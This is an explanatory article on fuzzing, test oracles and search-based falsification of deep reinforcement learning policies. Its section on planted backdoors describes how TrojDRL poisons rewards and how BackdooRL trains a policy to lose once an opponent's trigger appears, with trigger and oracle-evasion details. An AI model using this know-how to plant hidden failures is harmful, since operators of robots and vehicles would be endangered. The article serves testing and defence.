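# Fuzzing and search-based falsification of deep reinforcement learning policies

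## Policies, their failures and planted backdoors

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to control something, such as a robot's motors, a car or a video game character. The trained network is a policy, a function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. Developers usually judge a policy by its average score over many trial runs, but a policy with an excellent average can still fail badly in situations that those runs rarely or never contain. The cause can be a weakness left by ordinary training or a backdoor planted by someone with access to the training. A backdoor is bad behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen pattern appears.

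Automated search is one way to look for such failures before anyone relies on the policy. Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, runs many mutated inputs and keeps the promising ones for further mutation. Falsification looks for one run that violates a stated requirement, but does not try to prove that no such run exists. In practice the two overlap a good deal.

### A walking robot as a Markov decision process

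Researchers describe the task that a policy has to solve as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). In Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*, for example, a simulated two-legged robot has to cross slightly uneven ground. S is the set of states, which here describe the robot's posture and motion and the shape of the ground. A is the set of actions, here four motor speeds between −1 and 1 for the two hips and two knees. P gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state; in *Bipedal Walker*, a physics simulator implements P. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. R is the reward, which here consists of points for moving forward, adding up to 300 or more by the far end, a small penalty for motor torque, and −100 for a fall. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards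 count relative to immediate ones.

An episode is one run of the agent from an initial state to an end condition. The walker starts upright at the left end of the terrain, and the episode ends when its hull touches the ground or it passes the right end. The return is the total reward it collects during the episode, or r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … in the discounted form. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, which is an average over the randomness in the terrain and in the policy's choices. This objective gives no special weight to the worst episode. Training reduces frequent falls because they lower the average, but a fall that happens once in a hundred thousand episodes provides almost no training signal.

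### Physical state and observation

The walker's policy receives only part of the state. Its input is an observation of 24 numbers: the angle and speeds of the hull, the positions and speeds of the joints, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten lidar distance readings. The observation omits any ground the lidar does not reach. It also contains no coordinates, so the policy has no direct measure of how far along the course it is. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, point out that many tasks are for this reason better modelled as partially observable Markov decision processes, which add a set Ω of possible observations and a rule for how likely each one is in a given state. The literature uses "state" and "observation" loosely, and Gymnasium's own documentation calls the 24 numbers the "state".

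The looseness matters because there are two different ways to interfere with the robot. A tester can change the ground, so the robot meets a real bump and its lidar readings change as a result. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares fuzzers that work this way. For the walker, they mutate 15 numbers that describe the starting configuration, including the terrain. Alternatively, someone can overwrite a lidar reading and leave the ground alone. The policy may then choose a different action, but the next state still depends on the robot's true state. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues) writes this as sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ, a′ₜ), where sₜ is the true state and a′ₜ is the action that the false observation provoked.

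A search over terrain can reach only observations that some terrain would produce, while a search over observations can find inputs that no physical situation would cause. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) stresses that attackers are also limited on a real robot, where they can usually manipulate only part of the policy's input.

### What the average return hides

A good episode earns the walker about 300 points and a fall at the very start about −100, so one fall lowers an episode's score by at most around 400 points. If the policy falls in one episode out of 10,000 (p = 0.0001), the falls lower its mean return by at most 400 × 0.0001 = 0.04 of a point, which is too little to notice. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the chance of seeing no falls is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, and a single fall lowers the average of that batch by at most 0.4 of a point out of 300. Even the walker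 policy that Kang and colleagues tested, which fell within its first 300 steps in 1.6% of randomly generated configurations, would lose no more than 6.4 points from its mean return.

Counting failures instead of averaging scores is an obvious improvement, but it gets expensive quickly. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one has to bring that down to 0.05:

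n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds for small p because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The tester needs 186 episodes at p = 1.6%, about 30,000 at one in 10,000, and about 3 million at one in a million. Medical statisticians use the same rule in reverse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that after n operations without a certain complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n at the 95% confidence limit. Ten thousand episodes of the walker without a failure would therefore rule out, at that confidence, only failure rates above 3 in 10,000.

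In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. The median policy of the five they tested fell once in about 110,000 episodes. For a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than the training itself had used. The expected time to find one failure this way was 77 hours. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies, saved at different points of training, by random testing alone. By the end, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Most developers test a policy far less than they train it, and Uesato and colleagues warn that these developers would often wrongly conclude that no such failures exist.

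The failure rate p depends on both the policy and the distribution of situations in which it runs. If a policy fails only when a certain pattern appears, and the test distribution never produces that pattern, then p is zero, (1 − p)^n equals 1 for every n, and no number of test episodes will reveal the failure. The 3/n bound is still correct for the test distribution, but it doesn't apply after deployment if someone can make the pattern appear. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its formal account of a backdoor by requiring that the sets of triggered and normal states not overlap.

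### How poisoned training plants a backdoor

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to show that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a deep reinforcement learning policy during training. It defines a successful backdoor by comparing the backdoored policy with a clean, normally trained one. The backdoored policy should earn nearly the same expected return as the clean policy in the normal environment, but as little as possible when the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor, is present. The clean policy should do about equally well with and without the trigger. This last condition distinguishes a backdoor from a weakness that any policy trained on the task might have.

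Kiourti and colleagues attacked agents that play Atari games from images, using a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner as the trigger. The attacker sits between the environment and the learning algorithm. At regular intervals during training, the attacker stamps the patch on the image and changes the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it takes any other. Both reward values are necessary because the algorithm strengthens an action according to its advantage, meaning how much more return it brings than the policy's average action in the same state. If every action earned a high reward when the patch was visible, the algorithm would learn that the patch marks a good state, but one action would have little advantage over another. Penalizing the other actions gives the target action a higher advantage, so the policy learns to take it when the patch appears.

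The stronger version of the attack models a dishonest company that trains policies for clients. Here the attacker also overrides the agent's actions so that half of the poisoned steps contain the target action. The weaker version models a tampered training environment, in which the attacker changes only observations and rewards. In a third variant, which has no target action, the attacker substitutes random actions and rewards all of them.

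The targeted attacks worked with only 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million, or 0.025%. Across the games, the backdoored policies took the target action 99 to 100% of the time when the patch was visible. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in play with a paddle, they lost a life after an average of 20 to 26 consecutive frames with the patch, depending on the attack, which is about the time between two strokes of the paddle. A standard policy lasted 723 frames with the same patch. Without the patch, the backdoored policies lasted between 621 and 741 frames and the standard one 613, but the results varied so much from game to game that a tester could not have told the policies apart.

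TrojDRL requires an attacker who can alter the victim's observations. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL* (the attack is usually spelled BackdooRL), removed that requirement for two-player games, where the opponent's behaviour can serve as the trigger. First they train a policy to lose as quickly as possible, by reversing the reward and adding a penalty for every step. Then they write a simple program that plays a normal winning policy until the opponent performs the trigger, and the losing policy afterwards. Anyone who read this program would notice the switch, so they instead hand over a single neural network trained to imitate recordings of the program's games, with and without the trigger. The network has a short-term memory so that it can keep losing after the trigger, which lasts only a few steps.

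The trigger in the main experiments was an opponent that stands still for a moment. In four simulated contests between ant-like or human-like bodies, it cut the victim's winning rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, for example from 49.9% to 17.0% in a game where one player blocks the other's way to a finish line. The attack harmed performance without the trigger more than TrojDRL's did. In sumo wrestling, the backdoored policy won only 28.1% of its untriggered games, against 35.5% for a normal policy, a difference that a careful buyer might notice. Longer triggers did more damage but were easier to see. In a race between ant-like bodies, the victim still won 40.9% of games after a five-step trigger but only 5.0% after a hundred-step one. In the human-like version of that race, the triggered victim lost 20.8% of games instead of 52.2%, because 69.3% ended in ties, so a test that counted only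 defeats would have scored the backdoor as an improvement.

Later attacks have needed less and less access to training. *BAFFLE* (2022) hides backdoors in the fixed datasets from which some policies learn without a live environment. Rathbun and colleagues built an attack that works from inside a simulator and neither changes nor reads the rewards. They also transferred such a backdoor from simulation to a real wheeled robot, which crashed when the trigger appeared.

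### Patches, opponents' moves and rare states

An observation patch, such as TrojDRL's square of pixels, changes the policy's input but not the physical state. The attacker replaces each pixel s with (1 − λ)s + λΔ, where the mask λ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and Δ is the patch's colour. For the walker, a patch might be one lidar reading fixed at an unusual value. The untampered environment does not produce such an input, so this is a clear example of the p = 0 case.

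When the trigger is a sequence of an opponent's actions, the opponent makes moves that the rules allow, which change the positions of the bodies in the arena and therefore what the victim observes. A normal opponent could in principle make the same moves by accident, though Wang and colleagues note that their trigger seldom occurs in ordinary games. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) fits patches into the same framework by treating a patch as a trigger sequence of length one, chosen by an adversary whose only move is to place it.

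The remaining kind of trigger, introduced by Ashcraft and Karra, is a rare but legitimate state. They call a trigger "in-distribution" if the environment can produce the observation that contains it, and "simple" if it cannot. Their example is a grid world in which an agent has to reach a green square without stepping on lava. Some of the lava forms a wall with one gap, and a separate strip of three lava squares varies in position. When the strip happens to form a cross or a T with the wall, the altered reward function rewards the agent only for walking into the lava there. The trained policy reached its goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the cross, and walked to the cross in 94 of 100 episodes with it. For the walker, an equivalent trigger would be a particular sequence of bumps.

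Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, add a practical condition, that the circumstances should be "exceedingly rare" in natural play yet easy for the attacker to arrange. One of their own triggers, a single missing tile in Breakout's wall, is a borderline case. It looks like an ordinary Breakout screen, but they say the game's mechanics do not in practice allow it, so it falls outside the category by Ashcraft and Karra's definition. The difference matters for searches that mutate starting conditions, because they have at least a slim chance of finding a cross of lava but no chance of finding a tile pattern or a patch that no starting condition leads to.

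### Who runs the search, and with what access

A natural failure is a failure of a policy that nobody tampered with. Kang and colleagues deliberately chose robust policies for their comparison, but random testing still found failure rates of 1.1% for a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, 1.6% for the walker and 7.2% for a driving policy in the CARLA traffic simulator. The distinction between natural failures and backdoors is not always clear. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. It uses the term "natural trojans" for false shortcuts that a model picks up from its training data, and notes that an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger.

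The searcher is typically an organisation that got its policy from a vendor or a public repository and wants to check it before use. Many organisations do this because they lack the computing power and expertise to train a good policy themselves. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because the organisation that deploys a model often has little or no view of the data and process behind it. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated red team or a certification body test models before they go into critical systems. Policies are most naturally tested in a simulator or a "digital twin", a simulation built to match one particular real system. *Plan2Cleanse* describes this kind of stress-testing before release as standard practice in safety-critical fields.

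The tester starts episodes from chosen initial states or environment settings and applies an oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. A fuzzer stores and mutates these states or settings as its seeds. What else the tester can do depends on access. With black-box access, the tester can only run the policy and observe the results, as when a vendor offers it through a query interface. With white-box access, the tester can also use the policy's weights, its gradients, or the value network, a second network trained alongside the policy to predict the expected return from a state or action. Many fuzzers need only black-box access or something between the two. *BIRD* assumes that the buyer receives the value network along with the policy, and uses it for trigger reconstruction, a search for an input pattern that reproduces a suspected backdoor's effect.

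Vyas and colleagues also assume that the tester has a clean copy of the environment, as does *BIRD*. That assumption is harder to make after the attack by Rathbun and colleagues, since the simulator itself may have been tampered with.

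## How a test decides that a policy has failed

An oracle labels each run a pass or a failure. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes a test case as x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is the starting state and the key fixes every random draw in the simulator. A policy π that always takes its most likely action therefore produces the same run each time it is tested on x. The oracle, O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)), executes the run, records the states, actions and rewards, and applies a criterion TC that returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

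Choosing the criterion for failure is the hard part, because a bad outcome does not always mean that the policy is flawed. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, gives the example of a spaceship that starts at high altitude with limited fuel and an oracle that checks whether it lands. If there is too little fuel for any policy to land, the crash doesn't show that this policy is bad. To rule this out, the tester would have to know what the best possible policy could do from that state, and a developer who could compute that would have little reason to train a network.

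Unavoidable failures can be common. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) tested a policy for *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a small craft must land on its legs, in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*. They started the tests from states reached by random walks of up to 25 steps. When they searched for alternatives to the runs that crashed, they found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable.

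### Crash flags and return thresholds

The simplest oracle flags a crash or a failed task, using only events that the simulator already reports. Kang and colleagues fail the walker if it falls within 300 steps, and the driving policy if it collides or has not reached its destination within 200. They also use "crash" for the car in the valley failing to climb out within 200 steps, which involves no collision. Such rules count every unavoidable failure against the policy, and they miss any failure they don't cover, so a walker that stood still for 300 steps would pass.

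A return threshold covers more kinds of bad behaviour than a crash flag. AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that Kang and colleagues described but did not test, counts an episode as failed if its total reward is below a preset value. This can catch a policy that is slow or wasteful, but someone has to choose the value, and one number may not separate the cases that matter. In a highway game that Eniser and colleagues built, a crash scores −100, reaching the end of the road scores 100, and the discount factor is 0.95. After 60 steps, a car that arrives gets 100 × 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 points, while one that crashes gets about −4.6. A threshold of 10 would fail both cars, and a threshold of −10 would pass both. A return threshold is also no better than a crash flag at recognising a starting state from which no policy could succeed.

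### States from which another policy would do better

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) defines a bug as a state from which another policy could achieve a better result. Formally, a state s is a bug in policy π if |V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0, where V^π(s) is the result that π achieves from s and V*(s) is the best result that any policy could achieve from there. The tester chooses what V measures, and it need not be the reward used in training. If V is 1 for a run without a crash and 0 otherwise, the bugs are exactly the states from which π crashes and another policy would not.

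V* is usually unknown. Steinmetz and colleagues analysed upper and lower bounds on it and found that optimistic estimates do not help. With bounds alone, the only way to confirm a bug is to find a better solution than the policy's own. Their practical oracles therefore miss some bugs. One of them tries every sequence of up to two actions, then runs the policy from the resulting state to see whether it now reaches the goal. They tested this oracle on learned policies for planning puzzles. In six kinds of puzzle, every state was solvable, so every failure was a bug, and the oracle confirmed between 20% and 98% of the failures, depending on the puzzle.

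### Easier and harder versions of the same state

Metamorphic testing doesn't require knowing the correct answer, because it compares two runs whose results should be related. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers, which should return the same sum for (a, b) and (b, a). For policies, Eniser and colleagues compare a state with an easier version of it. Their testing framework, π-fuzz, makes a highway state easier by removing a car ahead and harder by adding one at a safe distance. If the policy gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, it could have avoided the crash by driving as it did in the heavier traffic.

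The argument also works when outcomes are random. Let P(π, s) be the probability that the policy fails from s, P*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve, and t an easier version of s. If the policy fails more often from t than from s, then

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t),

so some policy does better from t, and t is a bug. The highway game is small enough to compute the true answer, and there the oracle found on average 553 of 589 bugs.

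That proof assumes exact probabilities, but π-fuzz estimates each one from 50 runs and compares a state with up to 500 harder ones. Suppose the policy fails 10% of the time from the tested state and from every harder one, and no policy could do better. The chance of seeing no failures in 50 runs from one harder state is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, but the chance of this happening for at least one of 500 harder states is about 92%, assuming independent runs. The tested state would then wrongly look like a bug. Eniser and colleagues leave proper confidence bounds to future work.

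They also tried fixing the random seed, so that each state needs only one run. They call a bug found this way a "seed-bug" (unrelated to a fuzzer's seeds). It could be bad luck, since a decision that fails under one set of random draws may be the right one on average. In *Lunar Lander*, though, 98% of the reported seed-bugs also counted as bugs under the test with estimated probabilities.

The method's main weakness is that it cannot detect a failure when the policy does equally badly on both versions of a state. The changes also have to be small, because a good policy will rarely fail on a much easier state, and a bad one will rarely succeed on a much harder one. The tester also has to know which changes make the task easier. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) automates that step for planning problems with a complete formal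 description. It also computes how much easier one state is than another. For example, if the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal is at least five units less from t than from s, but the policy's cost is only three units less, then t is a bug even though the policy did better there.

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH* (2025) takes a less strict approach. Its tool has nine relations based on how a decision process unfolds over time, and it fits a pass-or-fail threshold for each by gradient descent. Violating a fitted threshold does not prove that a better policy exists, whereas a violation in π-fuzz does in principle. The relations were "highly effective" at detecting mutants, which are copies of the system with deliberately inserted faults, but this is weak evidence that they can detect naturally occurring failures.

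Training can also use the bugs that a metamorphic oracle finds. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the π-fuzz relation from crashes to returns. Its test runs the policy N times from each of two related states and reports a bug only if the policy earns less from the easier state in all N comparisons. If the two states were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in 2^N tests. The test was run after every 2% of training, and some later training episodes started from the bugs it found. The number of bugs fell clearly in two of the six games and slightly in two others, and results were mixed in the remaining two. High-scoring policies became slightly rarer. The bugs were counted on the same pool of states that supplied the extra starting points, so the improvement may be smaller on other states.

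### Checking against a second policy

A differential check runs another policy on the same input. Kang and colleagues count a failure only if an independently trained policy completes the task from the same start. They use this mainly to test whether the generated input is valid, meaning that the task is possible from it. Nobody can check this by hand for every CARLA input, because each has 66 numbers, including the route, the weather and the positions of other cars.

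This check is in effect the bug-state oracle with a single alternative policy, and its errors depend on how good that policy is. It discards an input when both policies fail, whether because the task was impossible or because the policies share a weakness. Kang and colleagues' reference policies for the valley car and the walker never failed in random tests, but the one for CARLA failed in 2.5% of them, compared with 7.2% for the tested policy. If the tested policy also failed on every input where the reference policy failed, the check would discard about a third of the tested policy's failures.

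Training a second good policy can take a lot of computation. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead train a "challenger" on recordings of the tested policy's own runs, which a crash-seeking fuzzer has already produced. They then start both policies from the same states and report an "optimality bug" wherever the challenger earns a higher return. They found an average of 2,518 such bugs in each of five simulated control tasks. They set no minimum margin, so a difference of a hundredth of a point counted as much as a fall. They also argue that the tested policy must be close to optimal if the challenger fails to beat it, but a weak challenger would also fail.

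### A car two metres from a wall

Suppose a car starts two metres from a wall too wide to steer around, and can brake at no more than 8 m/s². Its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2 × 8), which is 6.25 metres at 10 m/s and 1.6 metres at 5 m/s. At 10 m/s, the policy brakes as hard as it can and the car still hits the wall at about 8 m/s. At 5 m/s, the policy brakes at half strength, so the car needs 3.1 metres to stop and hits the wall at 3 m/s, although full braking would have stopped it in time.

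| Oracle | 10 m/s, full braking | 5 m/s, half braking |
|---|---|---|
| Crash flag | Failure | Failure |
| Return threshold of 0, crash = −100 | Failure | Failure |
| Bug state, with V = no crash | No bug, since no policy can stop in time | Bug, since full braking stops the car |
| Metamorphic, compared with starts closer to the wall | No bug reported, since the car crashes from those too | Bug only if the policy manages to stop from a closer start |
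| Differential | Input discarded, since the second policy also crashes | Failure if the second policy brakes harder |

The metamorphic oracle catches the weak braking only if the policy brakes inconsistently. If the policy brakes fully from 1.8 metres and stops, its crash from 2 metres is a proven bug. But if it brakes at half strength from every distance, it also crashes from 1.8 metres, and the oracle reports nothing.

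The verdict at 10 m/s depends on where the episode begins. If the car had started 20 metres from the wall, it could have stopped, and the starting state would be a bug. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, distinguish bugs from faults. A fault is a single decision that takes the agent from a state where some policy could still guarantee safety to one where none can. Here the fault is the decision not to brake just before the car gets within 6.25 metres of the wall.

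### What the oracles make of a backdoor

Even when a search produces a backdoor's trigger, the oracle may pass the run. For example, a driving policy might have a backdoor that makes it take a long detour whenever it sees a certain sticker. The car hits nothing, so an oracle that checks only for crashes passes the run, and a time limit or return threshold catches the detour only if it is long enough. Comparing the policy's returns with those of a second policy would catch it, provided the second policy does not react to the sticker. If the second policy was trained on recordings of the suspect policy, it might have learned the detour too.

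The tester also needs a trustworthy reward. He et al. score both policies with the reward that the tested policy was trained on, which makes sense when no attacker planted the failure. But in Ashcraft and Karra's grid world, the attacker had altered that reward. A tester who used it would count the backdoored policy as correct when it walks into the lava cross, and would report a bug in a clean policy that avoids the cross.

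If the reward is sound, a differential check can show that the policy failed where another succeeded, but it cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural weakness. Running the policy with and without the suspected pattern is more informative. A patch does not change the physical state, so the return should not fall unless the patch hides something the policy needs to see. Methods that reconstruct triggers use the size of this fall as a score. The evidence for a backdoor is much stronger if the return falls for the suspect policy but not for clean ones, as in TrojDRL's definition. Even then, the behaviour could be a natural trojan that nobody planted.

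### Counting unique failures

Most fuzzing papers report the number of "unique" failures found. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the seed or the trajectory differs. They defend this with the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the distance and once because it reacted too slowly. That can happen, but a tiny change to any of the walker's 15 starting numbers also makes a new seed, so the same weakness can produce as many "unique" crashes as the fuzzer has time to run.

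In one comparison, the most productive fuzzer found 11,945 unique crashes of the walker in 12 hours. Clustering the trajectories by similarity put these crashes into an average of 13 groups, or about 900 crashes per group. In the inspected examples, the walker fell forwards in one group and backwards in another, so the groups seem to reflect different problems, but the number of groups is not a count of faults. For the valley car, all six methods produced exactly two groups, although the number of crashes ranged from about 1,000 to 5,900. Two is the smallest number of groups the clustering score can handle, so there may have been only one kind of failure.

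Counting bug states can also count one fault many times. Jain and colleagues point out that if a car accelerates towards a wall, every earlier state in that run is a bug too, including the one in which it turned a corner 27 steps before. When they traced unsafe runs back to the decisions responsible, they found at least one fault in 86% of the runs, and almost always just one. Faults are a better unit, but identifying one requires proof that no policy could have stayed safe after the decision, which they obtained on planning models and small control tasks. Two runs that go wrong in nearly the same place also still count as two faults. Steinmetz and colleagues instead group neighbouring bug states into connected regions. They tested about 145 states per block-stacking puzzle. The policy failed to reach a reachable goal from almost two thirds of them, and these bug states formed fewer than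 eight regions on average.

The number of failures counted also depends on the fuzzer's settings. Eniser and colleagues found 336 seed-bugs in their *Lunar Lander* policy when they allowed test states to be any distance apart, and 59 when they required a minimum distance. The count fell partly because the fuzzer took longer to collect states that met this requirement. A backdoor can inflate the count even more. The trigger patch in TrojDRL worked almost every time it appeared, so a fuzzer able to place it could record a unique failure from nearly every starting state, all caused by the same patch.

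## Fuzzing guided by coverage of visited states

A fuzzer for ordinary software often uses code coverage to decide which inputs to keep. It takes a sample input, such as a picture for an image viewer, changes a few bytes at random, runs the program and records which parts of the code ran. If the mutated picture reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer stores the picture and later mutates it again. Otherwise, the fuzzer discards the picture. Coverage matters because a bug in a line of code cannot cause a crash until some input makes that line run. Lines that rarely run can often be reached only by passing several checks, and a random input is unlikely to pass them all at once. A stored input that passes the first check gives the fuzzer a starting point for passing the second.

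### What counts as new for a policy

Code coverage is almost useless for testing a neural network, because the network performs the same multiplications and additions for every observation, so a single input runs nearly all the code. Researchers have therefore looked for other measures of coverage, on the assumption that tests which exercise more of a model's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on the subject. For a policy, a fuzzer could look for new states of the environment or new patterns of activity inside the network.

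States are easy to count in a game where they repeat exactly. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts them in Super Mario Bros. Its fuzzer mutates sequences of button presses and scores each sequence by F = 2c + 1.5r₊ + (1 − |r₋|), where c is the number of states it visits that no earlier generation of sequences had visited, and r₊ and r₋ are its positive and negative rewards. All three are scaled to an absolute value of at most 1.

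Counting doesn't work for the two-legged walker, whose joint angles and speeds are real numbers. Practically every state of every run is new, so a fuzzer that kept all new states would keep everything. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead projects the states onto fewer dimensions and searches for areas that remain unexplored. Another approach is to estimate how probable a run is, given the runs so far, and treat improbable runs as new.

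### How MDPFuzz chooses, mutates and keeps seeds

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) takes the second approach. It needs only black-box access, which it uses to record the states the policy visits and the return. It mutates only the initial state, because changing a state mid-run could produce a sequence of states that would never occur.

MDPFuzz's oracle is a flag that records whether a run ended in a crash. Earlier tools for testing neural networks looked for inconsistent outputs, but these are weak evidence of failure in a policy, which often recovers from one odd decision. When Pang and colleagues forced a driving policy to steer hard left or right in one frame out of 100, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. Even when they did this in half of the frames, only 11.5% of runs ended in a collision.

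The whole procedure fits in a few lines. Here r(s) is the return from seed s, E(s) its sensitivity, and τ a threshold:

```
pool ← N random initial states, each with its return and sensitivity
failures ← empty list
repeat until the time runs out:
    choose a seed s from the pool with probability E(s) / (sum of all E)
    s' ← a random mutation of s
    run the policy from s' for M steps; record its return r' and its states
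    p' ← density of that sequence of states
    if p' < τ: update the density model with these states
    if the run crashed: add s' to failures
    else if r' < r(s) or p' < τ: compute E(s') and add s' to the pool
```

The sensitivity measures how much the return changes when the initial state changes slightly:

E(s) = |r(s) − r(s + Δs)| / ‖Δs‖

where Δs is a small random change and ‖Δs‖ is its size. A large value suggests that the policy's success is fragile near s, so the fuzzer mutates that seed more often. The price is one extra run for every seed in the pool. The last line of the pseudocode contains the two reasons for keeping a mutant. It either led to a lower return than its parent, which suggests that it is closer to a failure, or it led through unfamiliar states. Mutants that crash go on the list of failures and do not become seeds themselves.

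### Estimating how familiar a run is

Pang and colleagues measure how familiar a new run is by fitting a probability density to the earlier runs and evaluating the new run under it, which took 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of earlier runs. They found comparing each new run with every stored one too slow. With runs of 100 states and 17 numbers per state, comparing one new run with 1,000 stored runs took 54 seconds.

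A density over whole runs would have 1,700 dimensions in this case. The Markov property reduces the problem, because if each state depends only on the one before it, the density of a run splits into a product:

p(s₀, …, s_{M−1}) = p(s₀) × ∏ p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t), for t = 0 to M − 2

The fuzzer then needs only the density of single states and the density of pairs of consecutive states. The split is exact for the environment's full state. But MDPFuzz records the agent's observations, which for the walker contain only part of the state, so the formula is approximate in that case.

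Each of the two densities is a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of K bell curves:

p(x) = Σ φ_k N(x | μ_k, Σ_k), for k = 1 to K

The weights φ_k add up to 1, and μ_k and Σ_k are the centre and the covariance (the spread in each direction) of the k-th curve. Pang and colleagues use K = 10. The usual way to fit such a model, expectation-maximization, goes through all the data again whenever new data arrive. Their online version, DynEM, stores only three running averages for each curve: its weight, the weighted average of x and the weighted average of xxᵀ. These are enough to calculate φ_k, μ_k and Σ_k. A new state changes each average by a small step γ, which they set to 0.01:

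new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × w_k × (1, x or xxᵀ)

The factor w_k = φ_k N(x | μ_k, Σ_k) makes the curves closest to the new state change the most. The standard method also divides these factors by their sum, but the published pseudocode omits this step. Without this division, a very unfamiliar state would have a tiny weight and would hardly change the model.

For example, suppose the model has a single curve, so the standard weight is 1, and x is a single number. So far the average of x is 0 and its average square is 1, so its variance is 1. Then a run produces x = 4. The new average is 0.04, the new average square is 0.99 + 0.01 × 16 = 1.15, and the new variance is 1.15 − 0.04² ≈ 1.148. The density at 4 triples, from about 0.00013 to 0.00040, so the next run that passes through 4 looks a little less unusual.

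DynEM makes one such update for every state of an unfamiliar run. After a run of 100 states, the model's earlier contents retain 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of their weight. Recent unfamiliar runs therefore count for much more than older ones.

### Three iterations with small numbers

Suppose the pool holds three starting configurations of the walker, A, B and C, with returns of 290, 250 and 270. After a change of size 0.1, the returns are 288, 242 and 260. The sensitivities are 2/0.1 = 20, 8/0.1 = 80 and 10/0.1 = 100, so the fuzzer picks A with probability 10%, B with 40% and C with 50%. Each run has only three states to keep the arithmetic short, and τ is 0.01, as in the paper.

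| Iteration | Parent and its return | Mutant's return | Density of the mutant's run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, 270 | 262 | 0.5 × (0.2/0.5) × (0.1/0.4) = 0.05 | Kept, because the return fell |
| 2 | B, 250 | 255 | 0.2 × (0.04/0.2) × (0.02/0.1) = 0.008 | Kept, because the run is unfamiliar |
| 3 | B, 250 | 252 | 0.048 | Discarded |

After the first iteration, the fuzzer runs the policy once more to find the new seed's sensitivity. If it is 120, the total rises to 320 and B's chance of selection falls to 25%. In the second iteration, the walker earns a higher return from the mutant than it did from B, but the fuzzer keeps the mutant because its run passed through unusual states. The fuzzer then updates the density model. In an example from Pang and colleagues, this update raises a run's density from 0.008 to 0.048. In the third iteration, the fuzzer discards another mutant of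 B because its run passes through nearly the same states, which are no longer unusual under the updated model, and its return hasn't fallen either.

The threshold works less well for runs of realistic length. A density is not a probability and can exceed 1, so the ratios in the product can be above or below 1. If 100 ratios are all 0.9, their product is about 0.00003; if they are all 1.1, it is about 14,000. The product also depends on the units. Recording one position in centimetres instead of metres would divide every ratio by 100, and a product of 100 ratios by 10²⁰⁰, for the same run.

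### What the original evaluation found

Pang and colleagues tested five models for 12 hours each, after two hours of random sampling to fill the pool. Three were trained by reinforcement learning. A fourth learned to drive by imitating an expert, and the fifth was a set of networks trained by supervised learning for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. MDPFuzz found 598 crashes in total, with at least 80 for each model.

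| Model | Mutants | Crashes | Crashes per 100 mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,587 | 164 | 4.6 |
| Driving in CARLA, imitation | 3,160 | 89 | 2.8 |
| ACAS Xu, supervised learning | 161,628 | 136 | 0.08 |
| Three agents that share a space (Coop Navi), reinforcement learning | 530,805 | 80 | 0.015 |
| Walker, reinforcement learning | 6,695 | 129 | 1.9 |

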